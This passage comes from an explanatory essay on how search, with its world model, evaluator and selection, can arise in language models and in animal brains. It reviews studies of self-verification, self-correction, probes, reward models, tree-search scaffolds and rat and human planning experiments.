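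On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues think that answering and checking both depend on whether the model has learned the fact. However, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre found in *The Future of Facts* (2026) that models consistently learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to supply the answers and to judge proposed ones. Recognition could be well above chance while the models produced almost no right answers. With enough training, production caught up with recognition in most models.

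These results conflict less than they seem to. Song's models judged their own wrong answers, which came from the same faulty memory as the judgement. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. For example, GPT-5.4 could give the score of about half of the professional basketball games they sampled from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, discarding those it rejected would raise the accuracy of the rest from 50% to 87%. However, its own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject.

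The invented facts are good evidence that a model can learn to evaluate answers before it learns to generate them, because the training included neither kind of question. Evaluation can also be slower to update. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and continued training, the models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

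A model that answers a question thousands of times may produce a right answer that it can't pick out. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters attempted 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. As the number of attempts grew from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer, called coverage, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried to select the right answers by majority vote, by the scores of a reward model (a network trained to rate answers), and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the share of problems that the best of these methods got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

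When a model makes more attempts at each problem, the additional problems it solves at least once are mostly ones on which right answers are rare. Picking out those answers takes a much better judge. If one answer in 1,000 is right and a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, only 0.27% of the answers it accepts are right. For half of them to be right, the judge would have to accept right answers at about 1,000 times the rate of wrong ones.

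Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions to easier problems that had reached the right answer. Over 90% followed valid steps, so most were not lucky guesses, and a better judge would have had valid reasoning to detect. When a program can test the candidates, higher coverage directly improves performance. On a set of real software problems, the share that one model solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, because each project's own tests, an evaluator outside the model, identified the working solutions.

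In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tried to improve selection by combining 33 imperfect judges. They define the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the accuracy of selection. A large gap therefore means selection is poor, whereas in Song's definition it means the model's judgement is useful.

Their system, Weaver, gives more weight to accurate judges, and it estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree. Suppose that three judges make independent errors, and that each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Let a, b and c be their accuracies. The share of answers on which the first two agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is

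$$(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

If the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first judge is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. This calculation doesn't require knowing which answers are right, although Weaver uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often answers are right overall.

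The table shows results for 100 answers per question from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% |

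Self-verification barely improved on taking the first answer, while the combined judges came much closer to perfect selection. Weaver's judges were separate models, many of them specially trained to rate answers, so its success doesn't show that the generator could judge answers well itself. But a single model may contain more information about an answer than one check captures. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three different checks by the same 72-billion-parameter model, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

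### Correcting mistakes without outside help

A model could also use its judgement to revise a single answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and then answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly on these problems, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

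Revision helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If p is the share of answers that were right at first, c the chance of correcting a wrong answer and w the chance of spoiling a right one, this requires

$$(1-p)\,c > p\,w$$

At GPT-4's initial accuracy, c would have to be more than 21 times w. Changing 5% of its right answers to wrong ones would lower its accuracy even if it corrected all of its wrong answers.

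Earlier studies reported that self-correction worked, but they used the known correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Most of this improvement needs no judgement from the model, because each question has five options and two random guesses among the remaining four would have raised accuracy to about 88%. According to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models could repair a mistake once someone told them where it was.

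Reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, often appear to check their work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed eight of them on five sets of mathematics problems, treating everything a model wrote after its first possible answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the reviews in Huang's experiments added none.

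This measure doesn't count mistakes that a model notices before its first answer, so it may miss the most useful checking. But *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models often fail to recover from a wrong first step. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. The same paper examined 62 failures by DeepSeek-R1 and another model, and found that prompting them to look for the cause of the error and consider alternatives could improve correction. The models may therefore be able to judge more than they do by default. Longer reasoning doesn't bring out this ability in every domain, since Davidson and colleagues found that it made little difference to how well GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 recalled or checked facts.

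### Signals of correctness inside the network

A model's activations may contain information about whether an answer is right that doesn't appear in its written verdict. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, before producing an answer, whether they would get a question right. Such a prediction is a state value for the start of an answer. The predictions were fairly accurate, though less reliable on new kinds of task.

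In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. The predictions were most accurate when the probes used activations at the words containing the answer itself. Using a probe to choose among several sampled answers improved accuracy, even on some questions the model usually got wrong, so the activations contained information that the model's usual way of answering did not use. However, probes trained on one type of question often failed on others, so the models didn't seem to have one general evaluator that any search could use.

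Reasoning models contain a similar signal. In 2025, Anqi Zhang and colleagues used a probe to judge the models' intermediate answers. Stopping once the probe rated an answer as likely to be correct cut the generated text by about a quarter without reducing accuracy. Without the probe, the models kept reasoning past these points, so they weren't making full use of the signal to decide when to stop.

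Interventions give some evidence on whether such a signal affects what a model writes. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues identified directions in the activations of certain attention heads that distinguished true statements from false ones. Shifting the activations along these directions while a model answered questions about common misconceptions raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. This shows that changing these activations can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses them to compare possible answers. The shift could also have prevented some false statements by making the model more cautious.

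### Why a judge can be easier to learn than a policy

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They can adjust the model directly to favour the preferred answers, or first train a reward model on the same choices and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The second method usually works better, which is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same result under idealized conditions.

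They attribute the difference in practice to the judge being simpler than the generator. Suppose a robot has a map of a building with 20 junctions, each with three exits, and must learn from examples how to reach its charger. A policy chooses an exit at every junction, so there are about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) possible policies. But if the charger must be at one of the junctions, there are only 20 possible rules for judging whether the robot has arrived. A few examples can identify the right rule. The robot can then work out the best policy for that rule, without considering policies that are not best for any of the 20 rules.

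Swamy and colleagues argue that, in the same way, a simple reward model takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Reinforcement learning does the computation needed to turn a judgement into behaviour, but it creates no new information about the preferences.

The researchers tested this on models that summarize Reddit posts. Using a reward model gave better summaries than training directly on the same preferences, even with the same optimization method. A reward model much smaller than the summarizer selected summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries was easier than writing them. The researchers then removed this difference in difficulty in two ways. When summaries had to be only two words long, using a reward model improved the results by about one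 percentage point at most. It brought no improvement when the score measured word overlap with a reference summary, because a judge that has the reference could copy it.

These results fit the explanation, but they come from one kind of task and fairly small models. They also involve a separate reward model trained with its own loss, so they don't show that a policy would develop such a judge internally.

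Not all evaluators are easy to learn. Swamy and colleagues point out that a model that scores each next word by its effect on the final result is learning action values, which is about as hard as learning the policy. In the building, it would need a number for every exit at every junction. A model can therefore learn to evaluate finished answers early and still be little help to a search that has to choose between partial ones. The PPO critics described earlier had this weakness.

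### What remains after training on the judgement

Before they learn to search, many language models already have an evaluator that can improve the choice among finished answers. They learn it by predicting text, without a selection mechanism, which contradicts the claim that an evaluator is useless or can't be learned on its own. But the evaluator is often too weak to find rare right answers, and its strength varies with the subject and the size of the model.

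Training can also remove the advantage. Suppose the model in the first example learns to produce only answers that its judge accepts, in the same proportions as before, and the judge doesn't change. The model is then right 53% of the time, and the judge accepts every answer. Filtering again would not improve accuracy, so the gap is zero even though almost half of the answers are wrong. Song and colleagues observed something similar when they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had accepted. The gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of different sizes.

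The training also reduced the variety of answers. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it when given many. A search would therefore have had fewer right answers to find, and a judge that no longer separated them from wrong ones. Training on the model's own judgement can thus remove the benefit of search while many errors remain.

Kang and colleagues found that training on text that contains checking also mainly improves generation. They trained two models on solutions cut off after the first appearance of an answer or after as many as six appearances, keeping the total amount of text the same. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and better correction for only 0.3. The researchers think the extra checking helped by showing several ways to solve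 the same problem, so it may not have taught the models to judge.

The gap can reopen if training gets new information from outside the model, such as software test results. A model can then learn to reject mistakes that its old judge accepted, and harder problems give it new mistakes to judge. Whether the gap is then large enough for search to develop depends on whether judgement or direct generation improves faster.

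## Language models as world model and evaluator in a search program

A program can use a language model's judgement even if the model has never learned to search. It uses separate prompts to have the same model propose possible next steps, predict what a step would lead to, and rate how promising the result is. Ordinary code then compares the scores and selects which step to explore next. Such a program, which engineers call a scaffold, doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must already be able to predict and evaluate, and the code adds only the selection mechanism.

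### Reasoning via Planning

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, built a scaffold of this kind called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). They tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a goal. Suppose that a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. RAP repeats four steps:

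1. The program lists the legal moves, which here are to lift the yellow block or the red one. In other tasks, such as mathematics, the model proposes the steps itself.
2. The program gives the model the current state and one move, and the model describes what would change. If the hand lifts the yellow block, for example, nothing covers the orange one any more. The program updates its description of the blocks to match.
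3. The program combines two scores. One is the probability that the model gives to the move in that state, and the other is the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets.
4. Monte Carlo tree search uses the scores to decide which branch to extend, as in MuZero, but the states are short texts.

After 10 or 20 rounds, the program outputs the best plan it has found. The table shows the share of problems solved, grouped by the number of moves in the shortest solution.

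| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B writes one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B writes ten plans, any may be right | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

A perfect evaluator choosing among ten complete plans, shown in the second row, would still do far worse than RAP. Scoring each step was therefore much more useful than scoring whole plans. Some of the advantage came from the researchers' code, which offered only legal moves, while a model writing a plan by itself could break the rules.

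Hao and colleagues also varied the evaluator. Without any score, the search solved 2% of problems. It solved 14% with only the model's ratings of its own steps, 21% with only the comparison to the goal, and 46% with only the probability of each move. The last two together gave 88%, and all three gave 91%. So the search rarely succeeded without an evaluator, as the joint-requirement claim predicts, but even poor evaluators improved it.

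The most useful single score was the model's policy, meaning its own preference for a move. The world model makes this preference more informative because the program can present a predicted state as the start of a new, shorter problem. So a network that has learned only to continue plans may already contain a rough evaluator for a search. The researchers didn't test RAP without its world model, so their results don't show how much the predictions contributed.

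RAP helped much less on school mathematics problems, where each step is a sub-question and the predicted state includes its answer. It solved 48.6% of them in ten rounds, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten ordinary solutions.

### Tree of Thoughts

A scaffold can also work without a separate prediction step. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested one on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might generate 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program then uses a second prompt to have the model rate whether those numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It keeps the five best partial solutions after each step.

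The scaffold still relies on prediction, because each proposal the model writes includes both a candidate action and its predicted result, the remaining numbers. The evaluator looks ahead too, since the model tries a few combinations of those numbers before giving a rating. The three parts can be less separate in a single network than their definitions suggest.

GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of difficult games when it reasoned step by step, and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. With 100 step-by-step attempts at each game, only one of which had to be right, it solved 49%. About 60% of the step-by-step attempts failed at the first equation, and no later step could correct them.

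Yao and colleagues varied the selection mechanism on small crosswords. The full scaffold filled in 60% of the words correctly. Without the ability to return to an earlier state, it filled in only 20%, not much better than GPT-4's 16% without search. When the program stopped discarding states that the evaluator rated impossible, it filled in 42%. Yet this version reached the complete solution to four of the 20 puzzles, including three that the full scaffold couldn't solve. The evaluator had rejected some correct states because GPT-4 didn't recognize some rare words.

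### Parts from outside the model

Later scaffolds often replace one of the model's roles with something more reliable. AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, searches for mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. A network proposes each step and estimates how much of the proof remains. Lean carries out the step and returns what is left to prove, so it acts as an exact world model. It also confirms that a finished proof is valid.

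AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, then runs the new program and measures how well it performs. It needs no world model, because it can try each candidate and discard the failures.

Agents that use websites can't always try an action and then undo it, because some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to reverse. In 2024, Jing Yu Koh and colleagues built an agent that searched by trying actions on test websites and returning to earlier pages. Yu Gu and colleagues instead had a language model describe what each action would lead to, and their program scored the descriptions before the agent acted. Their agent depends on the model's predictions, but it can compare actions without carrying them out.

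The evaluation can also come from outside the language model. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes Retro-Search, which scores a reasoning step by completing the answer from that step and comparing it with the correct answer. This works only for problems with known answers, so it is better suited to producing training data than to solving new problems.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

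Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how the results of a search depend on its evaluator's accuracy. CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, wrote database queries and solved school mathematics problems by writing short programs. The researchers compared tree search with re-ranking, which generates a few complete programs and keeps the one with the highest score. They controlled the evaluator's accuracy by giving it the correct results and reversing its score at random with a fixed probability.

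Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, and it needed at least 90% accuracy to do clearly better. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

The threshold probably comes from the number of judgements a tree search makes. The search here gave each partial program the highest score of any completion it tried. If it tries five completions and all are wrong, the chance that at least one looks right is 67% when the evaluator reverses 20% of its scores, and 41% when it reverses 10%. This error can occur once in re-ranking but after every line in tree search, which also tends to stay on a wrong branch that has a high score.

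On the database queries, the evaluator had to be about 80% accurate before any method beat the model's single most likely answer. This qualifies the best-of-N formula, because the formula compares selection with a random pick, and a trained policy may already do much better than a random pick. Training would strengthen a crude search inside a network only if the search improved on what the network already did without it.

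Actual language models were mostly below the threshold. When picking the correct program from a pair, CodeLlama was right 49% to 62% of the time, GPT-3.5 64% to 72%, and GPT-4 Turbo about 76% on queries and 94% on mathematics. Information from outside the model helped considerably. On one set of queries, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67% to 90% when the scaffold ran each query, rejected those that failed and showed the model the results of the others. Even then, tree search solved 66% of the problems and re-ranking 67%. With a perfect evaluator, tree search solved 76% and re-ranking 71%.

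The 90% figure doesn't apply to every model and task. Ziru Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in the full searches because of GPT-4's cost, so they never tested a full search guided by GPT-4, their best evaluator. Newer models may also evaluate such programs more accurately. The benefit of tree search also depends on the method it is compared with. In the Game of 24, GPT-4's rough ratings were enough to make tree search useful because the model rarely produced a complete solution, which would have left re-ranking with few candidates.

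### Changing the generator and the evaluator together

All these accuracy experiments used the same model to write the programs. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore paired generators and evaluators of different sizes in the Game of 24. In this table, 2B means a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Generator | Best result without search | 2B evaluator | 8B evaluator | 70B evaluator |
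|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70B | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

Qiqi Chen and colleagues concluded that the generator matters more than the evaluator, and that larger models are not much better evaluators. Their results support the second conclusion only for the increase from 8 to 70 billion parameters. With the 70B generator, the 2B evaluator was so poor that the search gained almost nothing, and replacing it with the 8B evaluator tripled the success rate.

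The same improvement in the evaluator added 23 points with the strong generator and only 1 point with the weak one. As in the three-factor loss, each part helps more when the other is good, so the joint-requirement claim is partly right here. But in logic puzzles with only two options per step, where good candidates were easier to generate, the search helped even the weak generator a little.

### How well language models predict the next state

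RAP's world model had an easy task, because each Blocksworld problem had at most five blocks and the program kept track of everything a move left unchanged. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict how actions change the game state in a wider range of text games. They judged it too unreliable to replace a hand-written simulator. Even small error rates matter in a deep search. If each prediction has an independent 95% chance of being right, ten in a row have only about a 60% chance of all being right.

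*Qwen-AgentWorld* reviews later studies in which fine-tuning language models specifically for prediction made them substantially more accurate simulators. The gains depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the relevant behaviour the training data covered. In one of these studies, reinforcement learning improved the predictions further.

Researchers often measure a language world model's accuracy by comparing its predicted text with the real text, either exactly or by the words they share. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state as in the real one. For example, a simulated shop page could match the real page except that it lists a sold-out item as available. The same problem in model-based reinforcement learning is called objective mismatch.

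### Search in a model's own written reasoning

In all these scaffolds, engineers wrote the code that compares candidates and returns to earlier states. A reasoning model can do both itself by writing one attempt after another. Because it can read its earlier attempts, it can also avoid repeating them, unlike a program that samples each attempt separately.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason in this way, but it works much better for some models than for others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using Countdown, a game similar to the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning.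 Both models were poor at the game before training, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

The researchers used another language model to count four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results (verification), abandoning failed approaches (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the training, and its improvement coincided with an increase in verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of either throughout.

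In Countdown, these habits correspond closely to parts of a search. The model uses arithmetic to predict what a combination of numbers will produce, verification to evaluate the result against the target, and backtracking to move on to another candidate. To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues prepared Llama in several ways, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning.

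| Preparation of Llama | Performance after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions with empty or filler reasoning | About 30% to 35% |
| Solutions that show backtracking, alone or with other habits | Similar to Qwen or better |
| Solutions that show all four habits but reach wrong answers | Same as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical web text rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen |
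| Mathematical web text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

The filler text shows that Llama needed more than longer outputs. The wrong solutions show that the examples didn't need correct answers, because reinforcement learning could later distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, the most useful habits in this game, and weakened the other two.

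### Why existing habits matter

A short calculation shows why the starting point makes such a difference. Suppose that a model checks its work and backtracks in a share q of its attempts, and that it succeeds with probability p₁ when it does this and p₀ when it doesn't. If a single weight x controls the habit, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then the average reward J changes with x as

$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = q(1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

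Let p₁ be 0.6 and p₀ be 0.3. If the model already shows the habit in one attempt out of 10, the slope is 0.027. At one attempt out of 10,000, the slope is 0.00003, which is 900 times smaller. In practice, learning the rare habit is even harder, because training estimates the slope from a limited number of attempts, and most batches would contain no example of it.

Gandhi's experiment comes close to testing directly whether training can assemble a search from parts the model already has. The reward depended on the final answer. When the model already had the habits, 250 steps of training were enough, but the same training didn't produce the habits in a model that lacked them. This supports the claim that search requires all the parts together, for a model that starts without them, but it also shows how easily training can proceed when earlier learning has supplied them.

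The test has an important weakness because Llama was prepared with examples of the parts already working together. The example solutions came from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a solution that abandons a failed attempt usually contains a check as well. Reinforcement learning had to make this combination more frequent and more accurate, but it didn't have to join an evaluator to a selection mechanism that had developed separately. The results also come from small models and one puzzle, and longer training might have helped Llama even without the preparation.

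Other work from 2025 broadly supports this. Zengzhi Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better for Qwen than for Llama on mathematics, and they closed most of the gap by first training Llama on more mathematical text. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a Qwen model improved at mathematics even with random rewards, while Llama models usually didn't, which suggests that reinforcement learning can bring out abilities a model already has. But Weihao Zeng and colleagues saw verification become more common during reinforcement learning in small models outside the Qwen family, so the starting point may matter less for some models and tasks. None of these studies repeated the Countdown experiments exactly.

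A search written out as text is also easier to learn than one inside a single forward pass, because the model can reuse one evaluator for every attempt. Successful search in text therefore doesn't show that training could produce the same loop in a network's hidden layers.

The text also does not always show the whole search. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing evaluations, such as that a product was too high, and listed one attempt after another until it reached the target. The network must still have detected failed attempts in some way, since it stopped when it reached the target.

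Gandhi and colleagues found that verification and backtracking are uncommon even in mathematical web text, but that training on a selection rich in them was enough to change what Llama could learn. The people who wrote such text could already search, and their writing gave the model examples to imitate. A process that starts without such examples, as biological evolution did, has to obtain the parts of search in another way.

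## How animal and human brains came to plan

Animals that plan have brain regions that predict, evaluate and select. These regions also have functions that don't require planning, and some of them exist in species that nobody has clearly shown to plan. Evolution may therefore have assembled planning from parts that already had other uses (exaptation). Experiments can show what each part does and how the parts work together today, but researchers have to infer from living species the order in which they came together.

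### What the parts do without planning

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the mammalian brain, contains place cells, which together form a map. Each fires mainly when the animal is in one area. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* says the ultimate function of this map is efficient navigation. But an animal can also use a map to recognize where it is or to remember where something happened, and people who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can't form lasting memories of events. Bony fish seem to have maps too, but Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, note that nobody knows how the fish use them, and suggest uses other than planning.

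Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Once an animal has learned that a sound predicts juice, these neurons respond to the sound instead of the juice. The error in temporal-difference learning behaves the same way, so many neuroscientists think dopamine trains value estimates in the striatum. These values are enough for habits, just as learned action values were enough for the robot at the junction.

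The basal ganglia are a group of brain structures that help an animal choose between movements it can't make together, such as turning left and turning right. Their output neurons normally inhibit the brain's movement centres, and a movement starts when this inhibition lifts for that movement but not for competing ones. According to Mugan and MacIver, the basal ganglia are organized similarly in mammals and in lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage separated from that of mammals more than 500 million years ago. This suggests that the selection mechanism evolved before the two lineages separated.

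The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is thought to predict the results of movements. Fast movements end before sensory feedback can correct them, and people with a damaged cerebellum often overshoot when they reach for something. Some electric fish have a similar structure that learns to predict how the fish's electric pulses will affect its sensors, and cancels the effect so that the fish can detect other signals. In 1981 Curtis Bell showed that this prediction changes within minutes if an experimenter changes what follows each pulse. The fish has a small world model that takes its own action as an input, as search requires, but the fish can benefit from the model without comparing actions.

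### Testing whether an animal plans

A rat that presses a lever for food may be predicting the food or just repeating an action that reward has strengthened. Drummond and Niv (2024) trace these two explanations to the psychologists Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike. To test which explanation holds, experimenters first train hungry rats to press the lever. They then make the food less attractive by feeding it to the rats until they are full or by pairing it with illness. Finally, they return the lever but stop it from delivering food, so the rats can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something they don't want.

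Once the food has lost its value, a rat that predicts the food and evaluates that prediction should immediately press less, whereas a rat that relies on a stored action value should keep pressing, because nothing has changed the stored value. Drummond and Niv describe a second test, in which the food keeps its value but pressing no longer produces it.

After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food, but after extensive training they press about as often as they did before it was devalued. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still press less, even after extensive training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Planning and habit therefore seem to depend on different circuits, and each can control behaviour when the other is damaged.

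### Two controllers

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has two controllers. One uses a world model to search a tree of possible futures, and the other stores values learned through temporal-difference learning. When they disagree about what an action is worth, the brain uses the estimate with less uncertainty.

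The tree controller learns more from limited experience, because new information about one step immediately affects every plan that includes it. With stored values, the same information moves back one step at a time, as it did for the robot that learned without imagined steps. But each step of a search adds some error, which looking up a stored value avoids.

To get food, a rat must press a lever and then enter a food tray, so the tree controller searches two steps to evaluate the press and one to evaluate the entry. Suppose that its uncertainty is 0.005 for each step it searches, plus 0.010 early in training or 0.004 later.

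| Decision | Tree search | Stored value | Controller used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, early | 0.020 | 0.040 | Tree search |
| Lever press, late | 0.014 | 0.011 | Stored value |
| Tray entry, late | 0.009 | 0.011 | Tree search |

These numbers are invented, but the simulations by Daw, Niv and Dayan produced the same pattern. Rats appear to show it too, although the evidence about tray entries is weaker. Extensively trained rats also keep responding to devaluation when they can choose between two actions that produce different foods. According to the theory, this happens because the rats have less experience with each action, so the stored values are less certain.

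In the three-factor loss, a good direct response stopped search from developing. In the rats, by contrast, the planning controller is already in place, and a habit takes over only the decisions for which it is more reliable.

### Planning and habit in the same choice

Devaluation is a single event, so experimenters needed another task to measure planning over many choices. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people make about 200 pairs of choices each. The first choice was between two symbols. Each symbol led to one of two second-stage states 70% of the time and to the other 30%. In that state the person chose again and sometimes won money, and the chances of winning changed slowly throughout the experiment.

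Suppose symbol A usually leads to a blue state and symbol B to a green one. Someone chooses A, unexpectedly reaches green, and wins. A person who relies on habit should choose A again, because the reward strengthens that choice. But a planner takes into account that A leads to green 30% of the time and B 70%. If the win raises the value of green by 0.10, the planner should raise the value of A by 0.03 and the value of B by 0.07, which favours switching to B.

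People's choices showed both effects. In the model that fitted them best, the median weight was 61% for stored values and 39% for planning. Brain scans showed that the error signal in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. The researchers had expected it to reflect only stored values. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, then found that raising dopamine levels made people rely more on planning. So the two controllers are probably less separate than in the 2005 theory, and dopamine supports planning as well as habit.

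There may also be a form of control between the two. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes an animal that stores how often it expects to visit each later state s′ after state s, written M(s,s′). It combines these predictions with the current reward R in each state:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

If a food loses its appeal, R changes and the value of every state that leads to the food falls at once. The animal doesn't have to imagine a sequence of events or compare plans, so devaluation tests alone can't prove that it searches. However, if the lever starts leading somewhere else, M is wrong until the animal relearns it. A predictive map like this could have been a useful intermediate between habits and planning, although there is no direct evidence that evolution took this route.

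### The salt experiment

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed that a learned cue can change from repulsive to attractive without any new experience of what it predicts. They trained rats with a lever that appeared just before a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deprive the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, before the rats had tasted the salt again, they approached, sniffed and nibbled it, as they did with a lever that predicted sugar.

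A stored value can't explain this, because every experience with the lever had been unpleasant. The rats must have combined a memory of what the lever predicted with the current worth of salt. If w(o,b) is the worth of outcome o in bodily state b, the value of a cue is roughly

$$V(\text{cue}, b) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{cue})\,w(o,b)$$

If a lever predicts salt with probability 0.9, and salt is worth −1 normally and +1 during a deficiency, then a deficiency changes the lever's value from −0.9 to +0.9. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposed in 2009 that bodily states adjust the value of cues in this way. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, rats also change how hard they work for salt the first time they lack it.

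The brain mechanism is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt depending on whether the animal needs sodium. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, didn't reduce the animals' appetite for salt.

The rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment didn't have to choose between plans. A prediction and an evaluator were useful together without a search over actions, which counts against the strongest form of the claim that a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism are all needed together. As in the example of the moved charger, a prediction stored separately from the values stayed useful when the values changed.

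### Paths that the hippocampus runs through in advance

When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, its place cells sometimes fire as if it were moving down one of the paths ahead. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for such sequences in an open arena, where rats could take many routes. The arena was 2 metres square, with 36 possible food locations. The rats alternated between finding food at an unpredictable location and returning to a known home location for more. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 place cells at once, enough to reconstruct the path that a brief burst of firing represented.

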